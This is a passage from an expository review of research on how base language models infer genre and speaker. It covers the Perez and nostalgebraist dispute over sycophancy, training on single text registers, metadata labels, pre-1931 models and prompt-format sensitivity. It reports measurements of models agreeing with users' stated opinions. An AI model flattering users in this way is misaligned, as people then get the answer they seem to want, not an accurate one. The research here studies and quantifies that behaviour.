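A transcript prompt changes both the likely document and the likely speaker, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. The mixture formula can separate them if the speaker, s, gets a term of its own:

p(y|x) = Σ_g Σ_s p(g|x) × p(s|x, g) × p(y|x, g, s)

The genre claim is that a prompt works mainly through p(g|x), by making a conversation more probable than a worksheet. The persona claim is that it works mainly through p(s|x, g), by making a knowledgeable helper more probable than another participant in the same conversation.

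*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, even if the person writes formally at work and casually to friends. This definition suggests a way to test whether a base model is selecting a speaker or a genre. One could describe the same expert in an interview, a letter, a forum thread and a play, and then put different characters into one fixed layout. The model is selecting a speaker if honesty and accuracy stay the same for the expert across documents, and a genre if they change with the document and hardly respond to the description of the character.

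*Story Imprinting* (2026) covers part of this design. It reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble in stories used for training. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on stories with no assistant template, then used a few-shot prompt to bring out characters that were not in the stories. These characters selectively took on behaviour from the story characters most like them. The traits therefore moved from fiction into conversation, which a theory based only on document types would not predict. However, the effect hardly appeared in the base model's first replies and showed up only over longer conversations.

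Marks and colleagues give two examples that suggest the opposite. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format. The model treated the line as part of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that combines code and text, and completed the file's technical data. In the second example, a user's message to Claude Opus 4.5 consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model continued with Python code for calling Anthropic's service. The conversation labels were present, but programmers' scripts contain the same labels around the same placeholder. No helpful character appeared in either case, because the document was not a conversation. The persona therefore seems to shape the answer only when the document's genre includes someone who answers.

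A base model may also alternate turns correctly without keeping a speaker consistent. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used short conversations in which the assistant had already judged an action either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then made an irrelevant remark and asked for the verdict again. A consistent character would repeat it. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 7B switched verdicts with an average probability of 0.46, compared with 0.5 for a model that completely ignored the earlier verdict.

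### Do base models agree with the user?

This speaker's sycophancy, its tendency to give the answer a user seems to favour, has been in dispute since 2022. Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), tested for it with invented users. In a typical item, a researcher introduces herself, mentions that she rejects a certain criticism of her field, and asks whether the assistant agrees with the criticism. A model that ignored the introduction would match the user's view about half the time. Anthropic's large models matched it far more often. Agreement rose steeply with model size but hardly differed between models with much preference training, little or none. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected, because web discussions are often between people with similar views.

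The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, since the prompt gives a base model no reason to think that this particular assistant agrees with everyone. The post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023) repeats the test on OpenAI's models, using the questions about language research. The base models scored close to 50% regardless of size. Two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed strongly, but both had received further training. A commenter reported 56.7% for the GPT-4 base model.

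| Who ran the test | Base model | End of the prompt | Answers matching the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perez and colleagues | Anthropic's large models | "Assistant" label, then "I believe the best answer is" | Very strong preference |
| nostalgebraist | davinci | "Assistant" label | 53.7% |
| nostalgebraist | davinci | The same, then "I believe the best answer is" | 56.7% |
| nostalgebraist | davinci-002 | "Assistant" label | 53.5% |
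| nostalgebraist | davinci-002 | The same, then "I believe the best answer is" | 52.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B | "Answer" label | 71.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | "Answer" label | 71.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | "Answer" label | 72.1% |

Suppose the model were choosing between speakers, some of whom always side with the user while the rest do so half the time. If w is the weight on those who always agree, the rate of agreement is (1 + w)/2. By this rough calculation, a rate of 53.7% implies a w of about 7%, the newer base models' 71 to 72% implies about 43%, and their tuned versions' 92 to 94% implies about 85%. As nostalgebraist complained, that is a lot of confidence for a base model to have about an assistant it has no information about.

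Format doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Both sides used conversation labels, and the table shows that adding Anthropic's exact ending changed the results for OpenAI's models by at most three points, in opposite directions. Perez suggested that the difference came from the metrics. His team had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Nostalgebraist recalculated the results Perez's way, and they barely changed. Other readers wondered whether Anthropic's supposed base models had absorbed the 14 sample conversations through context distillation, but Perez said they had not.

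The newer results are also evidence against format as the explanation, since Yang and colleagues got well over 50% without any conversation labels. Their percentages aren't strictly comparable with the older ones because the team mixed in questions on philosophy and politics, had another model judge the written answers, and threw out answers that took no clear side.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested format more directly. The researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities towards B. They ran base models with the tuned models' conversation template and tuned models without it, and found that the template neither created nor removed the shift. Every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted more when the claim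 came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong.

Much of that shift occurs without a speaker or a genre. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which option is correct, yet it produced between half and all of the effect of the professor's opinion. Mentioning a letter in the prompt makes the model more likely to output it, as the surface-pattern reading predicts. In the base models, the user's or professor's opinion added about one unit of log-odds to this effect, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. The items that Perez and colleagues used don't name the user's preferred letter, so repetition of the letter can't explain their result.

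Yao and colleagues think much of the wider disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. Base models are swayed by a claim in the prompt, but they mostly keep an answer they have already given when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Post-training makes them abandon their answers more often. The distinction is useful, but it can't settle the original dispute, because Perez and nostalgebraist both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, partly on the same questions. The most likely remaining explanation is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models really differed, presumably because of their training text.

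### Chatbot transcripts in web text

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online. Recent web text used to train base models therefore probably includes many transcripts in which a character called the assistant helps, and often flatters, a user. GPT-3 could have treated the same speaker labels as part of an interview or a scene from a play. This might be why the newer base models agree with users more than OpenAI's older ones did, but it can't explain the whole dispute, because Anthropic's models were already agreeing with users in 2022.

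Published counts of such transcripts are hard to find, so the evidence for their effect is indirect. Huang and Cai followed 30 series of open models through training, using plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. They measured how much more often a model dropped the assistant's earlier verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user said something neutral. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. Text written as requests and replies can evidently change a base model a good deal before any instruction tuning.

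Other models don't follow the same pattern. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way to the user from the first version that Huang and Cai could measure. Apertus v1 8B mostly kept its verdicts until instruction tuning, although its pretraining text also included instruction-style material. Developers chose all this material deliberately, so its effect may differ from that of conversations that happen to be on the web.

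Descriptions of AI systems in the training text also affect how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Isolating the effect of the transcripts themselves would require training two base models on the same text, except with chatbot conversations filtered out for one, and giving both the same prompts.

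## Models trained on restricted kinds of text

Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register of the CORE scheme. This is the reverse of filtering one kind of document out of the training text, which would show what that kind contributes. Restricting the training text offers another way to examine the genre account, because it limits which genres a model can learn, whereas a prompt changes how probable each genre is for a model that is already trained.

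### One register per model

All the models have 1.71 billion parameters, and each was trained on up to 100 billion tokens of English web text that an automatic classifier had sorted by register. Myntti and colleagues used a lightly filtered version of the text because heavier filtering might have removed more of some registers than of others. Nine models cover the main registers. Two more cover large subregisters, news and descriptions of a thing or person, and another covers hybrid documents that the classifier labelled as both how-to text and informational description. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on a random sample of all the text.

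They tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from anatomy to US politics. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, PIQA covers the handling of physical objects, and SIQA covers social situations. In WinoGrande the model works out what a pronoun refers to, and in HellaSwag it picks the best ending for a passage. Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

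| Training text | Tokens available | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid of how-to and informational description | 70 billion | 46.5% |
| Random sample of all registers | not given | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 781 billion | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 416 billion | 44.7% |
| How-to or instructions | 100 billion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 545 billion | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 695 billion | 43.7% |
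| Interactive discussion | 314 billion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 32 billion | 42.2% |
| News | 404 billion | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 421 billion | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated | 306 billion | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 20 billion | 35.8% |

There was just enough how-to text for one training pass. The lyrical model went through its 20 billion tokens about five times, but Myntti and colleagues doubt that repetition explains its low score, because it did badly from the start. They also point out that none of the benchmarks tests poetry writing.

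Advertising and machine translation ranked near the bottom, as one would expect. More surprisingly, opinion did as well as how-to text, and news came almost three points below opinion, even though developers usually think of news as good training text.

The averages obscure large differences between tests. The how-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Informational description did best on MMLU and both ARC tests but was mediocre or worse on most of the rest. The narrative model did well on tests of social situations and pronouns but barely beat chance on ARC Challenge. Some of these differences probably arise because the training text resembles the test. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and PIQA drew on Instructables, a site of do-it-yourself projects, so both tests resemble the how-to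 model's training text. Myntti and colleagues also raise the possibility that copies of test questions had leaked onto the web and ended up in particular registers.

Mixing registers improved scores. A model trained on equal parts of hybrid, how-to and description text scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, a well-regarded public web dataset. Adding opinion as a fourth part raised the score to 47.5%, the best in the study. Adding narrative as well lowered it slightly, to 47.2%, and then adding interactive discussion lowered it to 46.4%. Each mixture totaled 100 billion tokens, so each new register displaced some of the others, and the discussion text may have lowered the score only for that reason. With only one model per mixture, differences of a point or less might not reappear in a second training run. The gap of more than nine points between lyrical text and descriptions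 is much more likely to reappear.

So the register of the training text affects benchmark results, at least for small models. The study didn't test whether it also affects how a model responds to instructions. On multiple-choice benchmarks like these, the testing software picks whichever listed answer the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer. A model that would follow every question with another question could still score well if it gave the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

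The scores also can't separate a model's knowledge from how well the test format suits it. All the models got the same prompts, and a question followed by a short answer is more common in some registers than in others. If the genre account is right, the discussion model should answer a bare question more often than the news model does, whatever their benchmark scores, because it learned from forum threads, where replies follow questions. Running the moon landing prompt through all twelve existing single-category models would test this without any new training.

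### Raw text and reading exercises

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, came closer to separating knowledge from the ability to use it in an answer. They continued pretraining LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on specialised text. They trained one version on abstracts of medical papers, another on a year of financial news, and a third on American court opinions. They tested each model in two ways. In the prompting test, the model answered questions without first training on examples of the task. In the fine-tuning test, it trained on such examples first, so it had a chance to learn the format.

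After fine-tuning, the specialised models beat the original in every domain, by 2.3 points in biomedicine, 1.0 in finance and 3.4 in law. With prompting alone, the biomedical model scored 41.7 against the original's 44.2, and the finance model 57.6 against 58.6. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the extra training gave the models knowledge but damaged their ability to answer questions. They suspect that text from a single field contains too few kinds of input and output. This is close to a genre explanation, since a medical abstract reports a study from background to conclusion and seldom contains a question followed by its answer.

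The paper describes the damage as drastic, which is too strong for the averages. In law, the average prompting score rose from 34.2 to 35.0, mostly because of a test on unfair contract terms, while scores for classifying Supreme Court cases fell. The evidence is clearer on particular tests, such as PubMedQA, which asks about medical research abstracts like those the models were trained on. The score there dropped from 59.6 to 52.6, and a 13-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 59.6 to 51.1. Scores on direct probes of domain knowledge rose, but only by about half a point.

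To repair the damage, Cheng and colleagues turned the same raw text into reading-comprehension exercises. A program searched each document for patterns it could turn into a task and its answer. The title became the answer to "What is a summary?" A sentence containing "is defined as" became a request for a definition, followed by the definition. Two sentences joined by "Therefore" became a question about whether the first implies the second, with the answer yes. The program added about two exercises after each document, and the model trained on the document and exercises together. In other versions, the researchers also mixed in requests and responses on many subjects from existing instruction-tuning sets.

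| Further training of LLaMA-7B | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

In biomedicine, the exercises only returned the model to its original performance, while in finance and law they raised it above that level. The exercises added a kind of document in which a task comes with its answer. They can't have added many facts, because the program made the exercises by rearranging sentences already in the documents.

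In finance and law, general instructions raised scores more than the exercises did, even though the instructions contained no specialised text. This suggests that a good part of LLaMA's low prompting scores came from unfamiliarity with requests, and that almost any text in which responses follow requests would help. Combining the two gave the best results.

The models trained on the exercises also did better after fine-tuning than the models trained on raw text, in all three domains. This doesn't fit the idea that the exercises changed only the format. Fine-tuning teaches every model the format of the test, so if the raw-text models had merely become less likely to answer, they should have caught up. Cheng and colleagues think that practice on a variety of tasks makes a new one easier to learn. If so, the exercises changed more than the genre the models predict, which gives some support to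 the view that tuning adds ability.

### Labels for the source

Myntti and colleagues sorted the text by kind and trained a separate model on each kind. Another approach is to train one model on all the text and label each document by source. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this with a 1.63-billion-parameter model at the software company Salesforce. They put a label called a control code, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews", at the start of each stretch of training text. Text from Reddit was labeled with the name of the forum it came from. CTRL learned p(x|c), the probability of a text x given its control code c. In terms of the mixture formula, the user supplies the genre, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

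The paper's examples show how much the label can change the model's continuation of the same opening. With the label "Horror", the opening "A knife" led to a scene with a scream and a spider. With "Reviews", it led to "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a star rating. "My neighbor is" became a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and a dispute over a swimming pool under "Legal". Given the label "Questions" and a question about the capital of India, the model answered "New Delhi" and then generated more questions and answers, as in a quiz.

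Some of CTRL's training text began with the address of the web page it came from, and the model learned to match its text to the parts of an address. Keskar and colleagues made up an address for a CNN story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush when the date in the address was 2007, Barack Obama when it was 2014, and Donald Trump when it was 2018. When they put the words "star spotted" in another made-up address, the model wrote about astronomy if the site was CNN's and about the actress Winona Ryder if it was an entertainment programme's.

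Labels also worked in combinations absent from the training text. Under the label for a Reddit politics forum, a French opening led to a post in French, although Keskar and colleagues found no French posts in that part of the data. Like the "TL;DR:" that worked after a news article, this is evidence against the idea that a prompt must identify one complete genre. The model seems to have learned the features of the forum and of French separately. However, these outputs were all hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how often the labels worked.

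Keskar and colleagues also worked backwards from a text to its likely source. They used the calculation that gives the genre weights in the mixture formula, but treated all sources as equally common because the true proportions favoured the largest ones too heavily. Many of the results are sensible. For example, the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" came out as most typical of a legal advice forum, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet as most typical of Project Gutenberg, a library of old books.

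But the ranking could depend on a single full stop. "Global warming is a lie." pointed to forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories, but without the full stop, the most likely source was the "explain like I'm five" forum. Oversensitivity to surface patterns seems at least as good an explanation for this change as genre. Post titles often lack a full stop, so its absence could be real evidence about genre, but it seems unlikely to make this claim more typical of a forum for simple explanations.

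CTRL always needed a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of labels in a model that also works without them. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the source website before each document, and the model learned to predict the document but not the name. For the last 10%, they trained on plain documents. Without this final stage, a model averaged 50.3% on ten tests when the name was missing, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

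With the final stage included, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7%. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the gain appeared across four model sizes and three text collections.

They then put web addresses before the test questions. The main comparison used five worked examples per prompt and an address made up to suit each test, such as one suggesting a fact quiz. The addresses raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with website names, and from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model. The effect was much larger without worked examples. The table gives the scores of the model trained with website names when the address was that of Fact Monster, a trivia site, or 4chan, an anonymous message board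 known for offensive posts.

| Address before the question | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The difference between the two conditions makes sense if the model uses the prompt to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Five worked examples already make it clear that the text is a quiz, so an address adds little. A lone question could come from many places, so the address matters more. On CommonsenseQA, replacing a 4chan address with a Fact Monster one raised the score by 7.3 points, with no change to the question or the model's weights.

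In another test, both models generated text freely, either with no prompt or after Wikipedia's address. Gao and colleagues collected 4,096 samples in each condition and scored them with a program that detects toxic language. The Wikipedia address lowered the toxicity of both models' output, and lowered it more for the model trained with website names. So an ordinary base model also responds to an address, presumably because web text already contains addresses, but training with them makes the response stronger.

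These results don't isolate the effect of genre, because Fact Monster and 4chan also differ in subject and reliability, and the word "fact" in an address might help by itself. Gao and colleagues found the same savings in training data when they replaced every website name with a random string, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Steering with an invented address does depend on the name's meaning, because a new random string would carry no information about the kind of site.

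Later work suggests that broad genre labels do little to speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared full web addresses with quality scores and with labels for a document's topic and format. Only the addresses helped, and a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores also help, while coarse labels of any kind make no noticeable difference. Coarse labels probably add little because a model can already distinguish a recipe from a news report after a sentence or two, whereas it is harder to infer which website a text came from.

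Training with labels may also make models worse at following bare instructions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden properties of each document. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring these properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a longer one. When a label usually supplies the answer, training does less to teach the model to infer it from a few words. A request like "Explain how tides work" is short and has no label. Nobody seems to have checked whether label-trained models handle such requests worse, but this result gives some reason to expect it.

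### A model from before 1931

The most extreme restriction so far is by date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The corpus contains no forums, help pages or chatbot conversations, except any that the filter missed. The filter did miss some later text, since the model can produce facts about the United Nations.

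For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin scored higher on average. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to the genres of the old text, because software transcribed all of it from scanned pages. A model trained on the uncorrected output of standard transcription software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%.

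Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write computer programs, a kind of document their training text doesn't contain. They gave the models a few examples of functions in the programming language Python, then asked for a new one, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, and larger models solved more. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

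Selecting a genre from the training text could not alone have produced this result, because that text contained no Python. Copying a pattern from the prompt and adjusting it is a better explanation. This ability was limited, since all the correct solutions were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Still, Levine and colleagues reasonably argue that swapping the sign suggests some grasp of inverse functions.

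### Instruction pairs from reference books

Talkie's makers needed pairs of instructions and responses to make it conversational. Existing collections would have given it modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas about what an assistant is, so they extracted pairs from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The books included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914). The makers then tuned the base model on the pairs in a simple chat format.

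These genres suit the purpose because readers use them to look things up, so each heading serves as a request and the text under it as the response. Someone who has to decline an invitation or ask for a job finds the matching heading in a letter-writing guide and copies the letter below it. A cook looks up a dish and finds the method, and an encyclopedia reader looks up a name and finds an article. The heading "Letter declining an invitation" needs very little rewriting to become the instruction "Write a letter declining an invitation."

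Layout also helps, because the headings in a reference book repeat in the same form for hundreds of pages, so a program can find where each entry begins and ends. The entries also make sense on their own, because the writer couldn't assume the reader had read the previous page. A novel contains plenty of questions and replies, but they are usually short and depend on the plot. A newspaper has headings, but they mostly summarise the story rather than name something the reader wants. An exam paper has short, regular entries, but it usually leaves out the answers.

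Reference books don't cover some of the tasks people give an assistant, such as summarising a document they supply or answering follow-up questions. The next stage of tuning was meant to fill such gaps. Levine and colleagues generated artificial prompts requesting summaries, information and the next turn of a longer conversation. The model wrote responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Direct preference optimization then made the preferred responses more probable and the others less so. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with talkie, which was then trained on a selection of the better ones.

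During the preference training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. The 2.0 is more informative about the manuals because it describes the model just after it had learned from them. It suggests that the manuals alone didn't make a very good assistant, at least by the standards of a judge from 2026. The rise to 3.4 is harder to interpret because the same judge supplied the training signal, so the model may partly have learned what this judge likes.

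It is unknown how much the manuals contributed. There is no rating for the base model before tuning, and no published ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what changes) isolates their effect. The preference training might have reached 3.4 without them. Pairs made from other books might have worked as well, in which case the conventions of reference books only made the pairs easier to extract. The modern twin would make a good control, and its makers offer it for such comparisons on their Hugging Face page, talkie-lm. Tuning both models on the same manuals would show whether a model trained on forums and help pages needs less tuning to answer.

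The judge also introduced habits from its own period. After preference training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", web articles written as a numbered list with a comment on each item. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie less true to its time. Numbered lists existed long before 1931, in rules of etiquette for example, so the training may only have made an old form far more common. Either way, the habit didn't come from how common lists were in the pretraining text, and a few rounds of feedback were enough to change the register of the model's answers.

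*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a base model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from one library's books. The researchers instruction-tuned the model without using a judge's preferences as a training signal. They took each response from a passage in a historical document and allowed it to contain only words from that passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "thou". They made a set of 1,000 instruction-response pairs and a larger set of 287,860. For a variant of the smaller set, they added 30 longer dialogues, half from British parliamentary debates and the rest from sources such as Dickens and catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through set questions and answers.

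According to Luo and colleagues, the tuned models are comparable with other historical models that had modern supervision. If so, old responses alone can do a fair amount to make a base model answer. All of these systems are limited, however. In the paper's comparison of base models on ARC Easy, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, against 50.8% for the largest GPT-2 and 77.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A weak reply from a historical model may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of practice with requests. The tuning data is also not entirely historical, because Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the old responses in the smaller set.

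## Prompt formats with the same meaning and different scores

The surface-pattern reading predicts that a change as small as adding a colon after the word "Answer" can greatly change a base model's output, even though the prompt is still clearly the same kind of document.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept a prompt's instruction, labels and worked examples fixed, varied its punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering, and measured how much accuracy changed.

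### A grammar for formats

The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text:

B₁(d, s, f) = f(d) s [text]

Here d is the descriptor, s the separator, and f sets the capitalization. Another rule joins fields with a string such as a newline or two vertical bars, as in "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]". A further rule builds lists of options, which can be labeled with numbers, letters or Roman numerals in various brackets.

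Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". The grammar also excludes some unnatural combinations, such as a newline after each label when the fields are all on one line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Some of the remaining formats are odd, with two or three colons after every label, so a few comparisons are between an ordinary-looking format and a strange one.

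### Searching for the best and worst formats

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Measuring it exactly for 320 formats and 1,000 test items would take 320,000 runs of the model. Sclar and colleagues' search method, FormatSpread, approximates the spread with far fewer runs.

The program keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Poor formats soon stop being tested. The program uses half its runs to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, starting the second search from the results of the first. With 51,200 runs, this method estimated the spread between the best and worst formats to within 1 point, compared with 4 points when the runs were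 divided equally among the formats.

The 53 test tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and the rest required one of a few labels as the answer. Each prompt contained the instruction, one or five worked examples, and the item to complete. The base models were Falcon-7B and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The tuned models were Falcon-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5.

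Sclar and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Under ranking, a model is right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options. Under matching, it is right if the text it generates begins with the correct answer.

### How far accuracy moved

With only ten random formats per task, the median spread under ranking was 7.5 points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, 76 points, is the figure people usually quote, but it comes from an extreme task. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

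A sample of ten formats will usually miss the best and worst ones. When the researchers searched 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, so a large model can still be sensitive to format. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, but its answers were scored by matching the generated text, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to rank the answer options.

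Spreads like these can change which of two models scores higher. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format.

The table shows two formats for a task in which the model decides whether a passage concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The formats differ only in their colons. The scores apparently come from LLaMA-2-7B with one worked example.

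| First line | Second line | Accuracy under ranking | Accuracy under matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| passage:[text] | answer:[text] | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| passage [text] | answer [text] | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Under ranking, removing two colons raised accuracy by 78 points, from 4.3%. Random guessing among four categories would score 25%, so a lack of ability can't be the only reason for the low score. A model that always chose the same category would be right only as often as that category appeared, so perhaps the colons led the model to choose one rare category nearly every time. This looks like the bias towards particular answer words that calibration corrected in GPT-J. LLaMA-2-70B's worst format for this task also scored 4%.

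The format with colons scores higher under matching, so it makes little sense to say that either format brings out the model's ability better. The space before the answer may be one cause of the reversal. Many models have separate tokens for the same word with and without a leading space, so ranking may compare strings that the model would not have generated. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this problem for answer letters in both base and tuned models.

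Other pairs suggest no simple rule. On one task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. On another, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%, but on a third, removing the same space raised it from 41.8% to 61.6%. Sclar and colleagues selected these pairs as striking examples. Across all tasks, a single change moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases under ranking and 24% under matching.

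### The same format in different models

If a format works because it resembles a common kind of document, it should help any model trained on similar text. Sclar and colleagues checked, for pairs of formats, whether the one that did better with one model also did better with another. The same format did better with both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of pairs, with both LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B in 56%, and with both Falcon-7B and its tuned version in 61%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

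The result for the two LLaMA-2 models is especially hard to explain by genre, because both models learned from essentially the same text. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since many formats have scores so close that their order means little. But the study also found frequent reversals between formats whose scores differed by several points.

Successive format changes didn't reliably move accuracy in the same direction either. When the researchers changed one feature of a format and then another, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about 33% of the sequences, which is what three scores in random order would give. We would expect a higher share if formats became steadily better as they approached a familiar layout, although changes with no real effect would also produce a random order.

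A simpler explanation is that a model that finds two answers almost equally likely will switch between them after almost any change to its input. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) reports something like this in tuned models. After small changes to the input sentence, answers changed most for the prompts and models with the lowest accuracy (a correlation of −0.88). The paper did not vary the format, but changing colons and spaces could have the same effect.

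### More predictable prompts

The genre account is better at explaining the effects of changes in wording. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) that a prompt works better the more often similar language appears in the training text. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in the training data of OPT, a family of models from Meta, so they measured perplexity instead of relying on exact matches. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

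The researchers tested four base models, Bloom (a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters) and three sizes of OPT. For each task, they wrote a few prompts and produced about 100 to 180 variants by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and translating them into other languages and back. The prompts contained no worked examples.

The differences could be large. When OPT-175B sorted news articles by topic, it scored 40.9% with the question "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The table shows the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy. A negative number means that more predictable prompts did better.

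| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Topics of texts (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The relationship holds for most tasks but is often weak, and for OPT-175B it is slightly reversed on film reviews and tweets. It is more consistent when the models translate single words and are scored on the probability they give the correct translation. On that task, OPT-175B's correlations range from −0.44 to −0.48 across nine languages.

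Genre can also explain why the translation prompts with quotation marks around the words were both more predictable and more successful. Writers who discuss words usually put them in quotation marks, and a prompt that ends with an opening quotation mark makes the model very likely to continue with a word.

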